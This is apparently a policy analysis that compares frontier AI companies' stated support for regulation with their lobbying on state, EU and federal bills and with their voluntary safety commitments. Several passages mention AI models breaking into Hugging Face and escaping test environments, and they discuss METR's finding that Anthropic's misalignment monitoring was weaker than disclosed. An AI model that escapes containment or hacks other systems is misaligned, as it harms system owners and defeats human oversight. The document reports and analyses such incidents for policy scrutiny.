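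A company that sincerely supports regulation should accept rules that burden it, while one acting strategically should seek exemptions and legal protections. Either might back a light rule, so support for SB 53 or the final RAISE Act is weak evidence of motive. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks when those laws passed. Anthropic had complained in 2024 that some companies still had no such policy and that others had vague ones. Requiring them to adopt clear policies would suit a company worried about a race as well as one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

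The liability proposals are more informative, because Anthropic's positions on them could cost it a great deal after a disaster. In 2024 it asked California to make developers share liability for catastrophes that other people caused with their models, if a poor safety plan had contributed. In 2026 it opposed a liability shield that would have protected it as much as OpenAI. Its requests on SB 1047 also don't look like an attempt to burden startups, because it wanted the state to be able to raise the bill's thresholds and so cover fewer companies.

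But Anthropic also tried to remove much of SB 1047's enforcement, and it never fully endorsed the bill. It may have risked little by opposing SB 3444, since experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and its opposition embarrassed a competitor. Overall, Anthropic's record fits the sincere explanation better than the strategic one, though it has preferred rules that let companies decide what their safety plans contain.

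OpenAI's record up to April 2026 fits the strategic explanation better. It opposed the more burdensome bill, asked to satisfy the lighter one through commitments it had already made, and then supported a bill with a liability shield. Since May it has endorsed audits and several stricter bills. Forkast links this change to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI endorsed SB 315 two months before it confirmed the break-in. Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes, or that Lehane might simply be "reading the room". If OpenAI expected regulation anyway, it would have had good reason to help write it.

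The cost of the audits is also unclear. Transformer read the two endorsements as a sign that the companies did not expect SB 315 to be onerous. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, but the developer still decides how demanding that framework is. A law that let officials block a release would be a harder test of the companies' support for regulation. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, which means as early as August 2026. Its response to the next strict bill should help show whether it supports such rules.

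### Opposing a bad bill in good faith

The companies' best defense is that one can want a law and still oppose a bad one. SB 1047 had drafting problems. For example, Anthropic pointed out that one clause could be read to stop outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. People outside the AI companies objected too. In a letter sent after the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's design. Some of the bill's critics in Congress represented California and had a local industry to consider, but that doesn't make their objections wrong.

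This defense works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic said what it wanted changed, and it viewed the bill more favorably after legislators made some of those changes. OpenAI objected to any state regulation of frontier models. That objection can also be sincere, because federal agencies know more about weapons and a single national rule is easier to follow than fifty. But a developer that holds this view should be willing to accept comparable duties from Congress, and in 2024 OpenAI gave no example of a bill that contained them.

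By September 2026 OpenAI was calling on Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. It no longer treated state laws as an obstacle to them. Lehane described the company's support for California's bills as "reverse federalism", in which state laws provide the model for a national one. The conflicting state rules that OpenAI had warned about have not appeared so far, at least for catastrophic risk. New York copied most of California's law, and Illinois mainly added audits. OpenAI could not have known this in 2024, but the risk of conflicting rules is now a weaker argument against the next state bill.

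## Words and positions compared: Brussels and Washington

State lawmakers mostly asked frontier developers to publish plans and report accidents. The European Commission can take a model off the market in 27 countries, and Congress can override every state AI law at once, so developers have more reason to lobby them than to lobby the states. The record in Brussels also includes a paper OpenAI wrote for officials rather than for the public.

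### What OpenAI told EU officials in private

In spring 2023 Sam Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. That June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The documents showed that OpenAI had spent part of the previous year trying to narrow the AI Act.

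The draft Act put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. OpenAI feared that officials would treat every general-purpose model as high-risk because a customer might use it that way. Three of its employees raised this with the Commission in June 2022. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself". Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that used a model for a risky purpose, not on those that built it.

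| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Text the European Parliament approved, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted, with a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
| Drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for a human's | Granted |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Largely granted, according to Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now |

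Leufer said OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused to let the EU make them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A Commission source told Perrigo that at the first meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

The contradiction is real but smaller than it appears. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's world tour, so he may have changed his mind. One can also favor strict rules for the most powerful models and still think it silly to regulate a tool that drafts job advertisements. But Altman was no keener on the Act after he began publicly calling for regulation. In May 2023 he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon withdrew the threat.

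The documents are also weaker evidence of influence than the table suggests, because two much larger companies had asked for much the same thing. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, still regulates OpenAI through a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

### Who shaped the Code of Practice

That chapter left most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts and took written comments on each. The Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

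Model developers also had their own workshops with the expert drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. It said other participants had far fewer chances to speak directly to the drafters, and at some meetings could do little more than vote online for questions they liked.

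The drafters' side has a good legal argument, because the AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up codes and gives campaigners and academics a supporting role. The drafters also needed to know whether a test was feasible, and developers could tell them that better than anyone else. But a developer can use the same meeting to explain both why a test is impossible and why it would be inconvenient, and people who weren't there can't tell how much of each the drafters heard.

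The drafts show one clear retreat. The third, in March 2025, moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks developers must always assess to those they should consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month, complaining that the Code did too little about risks to reliable information. The drafters could answer that the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and older software can also discriminate. Still, the change suited developers, whose own safety frameworks mostly dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

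However, the final Code went beyond those frameworks by requiring signatories to assess harmful manipulation. This meant asking OpenAI to assess a risk similar to persuasion, which it had removed from the main risks in its own framework that April.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code, though Google warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, whereas the drafters thought they were only filling in details. Meta still had to follow the Act, but it avoided making promises it thought the law didn't require.

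A company could sign the Code and still want the law delayed. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Kaplan said Meta shared their concerns. A trade group whose members include Google and Meta had also called for a pause. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the EU adopted that delay in 2026. The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, so it gave frontier developers little relief as model builders.

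### Altman's two testimonies

Altman made his most specific proposals for regulation to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He called for safety standards, independent audits, and an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could "take that license away". He wanted to exempt smaller companies and less capable open-source models.

In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, strongly opposed European-style rules. When Cruz asked about requiring government approval for AI releases, he said it would be "disastrous". Altman still favored some regulation, provided it did not slow American companies down, and he thought complying with fifty sets of state rules would be very hard.

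Altman's stated reason was competition with China. He told the committee that America was ahead in AI, but not by a huge amount. That lead did look less secure than in 2023, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model in January. The politics had changed too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that had come to worry about overregulation and actively opposed state rules on frontier AI. Altman needed that government's help with chips and power plants, so he had a reason to say what it wanted to hear.

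The 2023 proposal also fits badly with the theory that OpenAI wanted a license to keep competitors out. By 2025 OpenAI had many more serious competitors, so a barrier to entry should have been more useful to it, yet Altman had turned against licensing. He may have concluded that a license would slow OpenAI too, or that Congress would never pass one. Either way, his reversal weakens the case that the proposal was sincere about as much as it weakens the case that it was meant to exclude rivals.

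### Attempts to override state laws

Two weeks after Altman's second testimony, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. In the Senate, a budget bill can pass with a simple majority only if its provisions concern the budget, and a ban on state laws has little to do with it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to solve this by requiring states to comply with the ban if they wanted funds from a federal broadband program. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

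The developers took different sides. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pressed senators to keep the ban. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it too blunt. He asked Congress instead for a transparency law, which he said could eventually supersede state laws.

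Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass a ban, this time by attaching it to the annual defense bill, but failed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The order also put some states' broadband money at risk. But a president can't repeal a state law, so the order also called for a bill to send to Congress.

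In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that combined federal duties with preemption of state laws. The preemption would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good.

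On July 23, its sponsors narrowed it by introducing the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would have overridden state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. It would still have displaced most of SB 53.

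Public opposition to preemption grew after the summer's break-ins by AI models. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In November Trahan revised FRONTIER to set such a minimum. Over eighteen months, the main proposal in Congress had changed from a ban on state laws, with no federal rules to replace them, to a federal law that allowed stronger state laws.

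### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would have new frontier models pass through CAISI, with private assessors evaluating them. The Institute for Security and Technology's annotated copy, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that this review can only be as strong as CAISI, which is still small and would need the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also questions why the country should build a market of private assessors from nothing when there are only about five frontier labs and the government might test their models faster itself.

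The blueprint also supports liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for developers, the opposite of the liability shield in the Illinois bill that OpenAI had supported that spring. But this is a single principle, and according to the commentary, the rest of the framework depends on someone turning it into a workable rule.

Anthropic wrote a confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained proposals the company had been making to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

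The draft would require outside evaluators to examine frontier developers and their models. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To stop a release, Commerce would then have to go to federal court and prove a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency could suspend a model.

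The most detailed criticism came from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves without a license or federal standards, so Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order to block a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

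The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. It would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Amodei had said in 2025 that a federal law might supersede state ones, so this was not a complete reversal. But Commerce could not have raised the standards without another act of Congress. The draft would therefore have made stricter rules harder to adopt around the time Anthropic had once thought they might make sense.

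Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved. After the export controls of June 2026, it might reasonably distrust a law that let the Commerce Department stop a release on its own authority. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, concluding that Anthropic now worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone.

Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

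### Three bills in December 2026

By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

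| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organizations | The new regulator could block it | Survive |
| MONITOR | Independent organizations | By refusing the approval every advanced model would need before release | Survive |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block it | Survive |
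| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom developers may pay | Commerce would have to persuade a federal court | Many overridden |

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the bills and has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE has them, and its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would help a company if an escaped model broke into its servers. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues see SAFE's timetable as its main weakness. Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

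None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through House committees in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that Congress doesn't pass expire in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills may then have a better chance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. But President Trump could veto a bill, and only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new one.

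MONITOR and SAFE were only days old in early December, so developers' earlier proposals are the best guide to what they would accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted outside evaluation, which all three bills include. The private assessors in FRONTIER and MONITOR are closer to both companies' plans than the government evaluators in SAFE. OpenAI's principle on liability could fit SAFE, depending on the details. Anthropic's draft conflicts with all three bills on state laws and on how easily the government could block a model.

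MONITOR is particularly awkward for OpenAI because it closely resembles the licensing system that Altman requested in 2023 and rejected in 2025. SAFE's limits on growth test a different promise, made in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. SAFE would provide such a tool, but only in the United States. A signatory could consistently oppose SAFE because it would not bind China, but should then be able to say what first step would be acceptable.

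### Whether safety warnings serve to exclude rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. JD Vance had made a similar argument in the Senate in 2024, when he worried that chief executives who already had an advantage were warning of terrible dangers to get rules that would protect their position. Schiff takes the executives' warnings more at face value. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he welcomed the fact that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

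Amodei answered Sacks a week later. He wrote that hurting startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. The second point is stronger, although SB 53 exempts these companies from most, but not all, of its duties. The first applies to startups that build products on Claude, but not to those that compete with Anthropic by training their own large models.

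The federal bills have tended to spare small companies too. The June draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even from duties that California puts on small frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and tied its higher tiers to spending on AI development. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, gives the act's thresholds as $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, which few startups come close to.

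The charge is more plausible when applied to a well-funded newcomer that has only just reached the thresholds. Suppose audits and reports cost every covered developer a hypothetical $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so it would pay 0.03% of its revenue. The newcomer has $50 million in annual revenue and spends about $333 million a year on AI, so it would pay 40% of its revenue but add only 6% to its AI spending. Its investors would probably notice the cost but not abandon the company over it.

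Anthropic's leaked draft is also hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude rivals. A company with that aim would want expensive audits and few auditors, but the draft would have let auditors certify themselves and compete on price. Its obstacles to blocking a model would have protected OpenAI, Google and a newcomer as much as Anthropic. The draft looks more like the other kind of capture, in which an industry keeps the rules weak. A year after Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, its critics had better evidence that it wanted too little.

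Licensing deserves more suspicion than audits because it can keep a competitor's model off the market. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so a cautious official might refuse to license a powerful open model. That would remove some of the lowest-priced competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face. Limits on how fast models improve could also protect whoever is ahead. If the leading model scores 100, a rival's scores 80 and the law lets each improve by 10 points a year, the rival never catches up. If the law slows only models that score above 95, the rival can close most of the gap. A leading developer that supported the first version would be asking for a rule that preserved its lead, even if its warnings were sincere.

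## Voluntary commitments checked against conduct

Frontier developers made promises to the Biden White House in 2023, to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. None of these carries a penalty of its own, so the main check has come from researchers who compare the promises with what the companies publish. The scores are generally low, but a company can lose points because it did nothing or because it never wrote about what it did.

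### What sixteen companies promised in 2023

The first comprehensive study of the 2023 promises came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI is not on the list. The companies made eight commitments:

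- Test models by trying to make them misbehave, which developers call red-teaming, and let outsiders do the same.
- Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.
- Reward outsiders who find flaws.
- Help people recognize AI-generated sound and pictures.
- Report publicly on what models can and can't do.
- Research the risks to society.
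- Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read literally, it let a company release a model that matched GPT-4 without being bound by the commitments. For the September signatories, the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Biden's executive order on AI was revoked after the change of president, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

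### Thirty questions about each company

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. For each company and question, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point if they found enough evidence. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

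The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The top six, which each scored at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They may do more safety work than the other companies, or they may just have more staff to document it.

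Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. With three questions per company, the average works out to 8 of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those 8 points.

### Failing to act and failing to disclose

A zero in this study means only that the researchers did not find enough evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it. If everything the companies published was true, the average company kept at least 53% of its commitments and possibly all of them. But the researchers could not check the companies' statements, so the real figure could also be lower than 53%.

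The security score is especially hard to interpret. A company has good reason not to describe its defenses to thieves, and some of the eleven mostly don't develop models, so they may have had little to protect. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models, though it still had unreleased ones to guard. But five companies disclosed something about their security without apparent harm, and Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

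The score also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company that promised to carry on as before could get full marks. OpenAI had already published results from outside red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such testing.

The researchers recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, suit the kind of company that signs, and let the public check whether they were kept. For example, a company could promise to publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did about each commitment. Silence would then be much less ambiguous, because a company that didn't publish the report would clearly have broken its promise.

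### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

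Sixteen companies signed the commitments in Seoul and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. This is a clearer failure than a zero for weight security, because the signatories had promised to publish their frameworks, and even an excellent unpublished one would not meet that promise.

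### What the published frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Unlike Wang, they assessed how much each company had promised, not whether it had kept those promises.

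Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%. The table divides the scores by subject.

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
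| Identification: finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: deciding how much risk is too much | 17% | 39% |

These scores depend heavily on the benchmark. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was also the lead author of the risk management scheme behind the criteria. A young industry was also likely to score badly when compared with nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may be natural. The 54% figure is a fairer target because at least one developer has already made each of the promises included in it.

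The gap is widest in governance, where developers also have the weakest excuse. A developer can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model escapes control, but it needs no new science to appoint a senior executive responsible for risk. The median score for having one was still zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

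Many of the promises are also too vague to break. Companies write that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, or that they will act "as appropriate". Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that promises to avoid unacceptable risk probably can't be found to have broken its promise, unlike one that promises to stop if the yearly chance of a given disaster exceeds one in 10,000.

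Several companies measure the risk from a model against what competitors' models already make possible. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if a rival sells the same thing. But if each company allows itself to add up to 10% to the risk already on the market, five successive releases can raise that risk by 61% without any company breaking its commitment.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes publicly. The researchers conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They note that a framework may not describe what a company does, and that they mostly graded whether a promise was present, not how good it was.

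Companies score well in the two studies for different reasons. A company can more easily produce evidence that it has kept its promises when they are vague, while precise promises give critics more to check. OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% are therefore not evidence of which company was safer.

### What an outside reviewer can learn from private documents

Researchers who read only public documents can't see how a company applies its rules, which tests it left out, or what its staff objected to. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, argues that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It recommends audits by outsiders with deep, secure access to private information, and says that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

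METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to this than the scorecards do. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which examined the risk of its models causing harm by acting on their own against the company's intentions, a problem known as misalignment. The report rated the risk that the models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave METR both the public text and an unredacted draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and published METR's opinion alongside its own.

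METR did this again in early 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's report and a revised version it received on March 3, and explained how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. That spring METR also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where marked in the text, nothing the companies asked METR to leave out was important to its conclusions.

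METR's review of October 20, 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had claimed in its report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

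METR agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. Agreement based on the models' limited capabilities also stops being justified as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wang's study could only penalize companies for not disclosing good work, and no scorecard based on public documents could have found that the withheld material made Anthropic look worse.

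Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic the evidence. But it could have refused, and a company with more to hide presumably would. METR's reviews are therefore most informative about the companies most willing to give it access.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that Trump and six technology leaders signed on September 29, 2026 would give every signatory an outside examiner. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord.

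The text takes up about a page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promises:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
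2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the clause on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. If those meetings produce strict common standards, each company will have less reason to cut corners for fear of falling behind the others. But the companies could equally settle on standards they all find easy to meet.

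Some of this would be new, because the second and fourth layers require something like internal audit, and most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded contained nothing creditable about it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the main choices as what the auditors examine, whether they are employees or contractors, how often they work, and how much sensitive information they see, but the accord specifies only that the team is internal.

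The third layer has the same weakness as Illinois's audit law: the company sets the standard that the auditor applies. If a developer decides to review 1% of the sessions in which its models work unsupervised, and does so, the auditor can report that the control is operating as intended without asking whether 1% is enough.

The accord also doesn't specify what happens after a bad finding, beyond the promise to fix problems. It sets no time limit and doesn't require a company to delay a release, tell the government or publish the audit. The text says the four layers will give the public confidence, but the auditors report to the board.

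A report to the board could still matter, because directors who ignored an auditor's written warning would be more exposed to an oversight suit.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had done. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI again, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

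### Who counts as independent

The accord describes both the auditor and the board committee as "independent" but doesn't define the word for either. Stock exchange rules set out which directors of a listed company are independent, but the accord doesn't adopt them, and some signatories are private.

The most specific proposal for auditors appeared eleven days before the accord. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations welcomed AI companies' calls for evaluators to work inside the companies. They said that for these evaluators to be credible, no AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Evaluators should publish their methods and findings and control what they write. A company should also use several evaluators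 and let them disagree in public.

Financial independence doesn't settle every objection to an evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. An evaluator with strong views about AI risk might exaggerate it, while one that hopes for more work from the same developer might understate it. Understatement seems the greater danger when the developer chooses whom to hire.

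Some of the accord's critics would gain from a stricter version. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) appeared in Fortune under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal. The article discloses that Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells the accredited AI assurance services it discusses. If the government accepted only accredited auditors, firms like Schellman would gain customers, and small nonprofit evaluators might have to pay for accreditation or drop out. The AI Evaluator Forum also has an interest, since its conditions would suit specialist evaluators better than a large firm that sells a developer other services. Despite these interests, the critics are right that the accord doesn't say who may be an auditor.

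The commitment also doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a review of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even against deception. A signatory could choose the easiest level, or something below it, and still keep its promise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A developer with a weak audit can say that an independent expert has checked its controls, which may reassure customers and legislators more than it should.

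### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published some after its AI task force met with the companies. The table uses the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and adds what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
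| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company says so |

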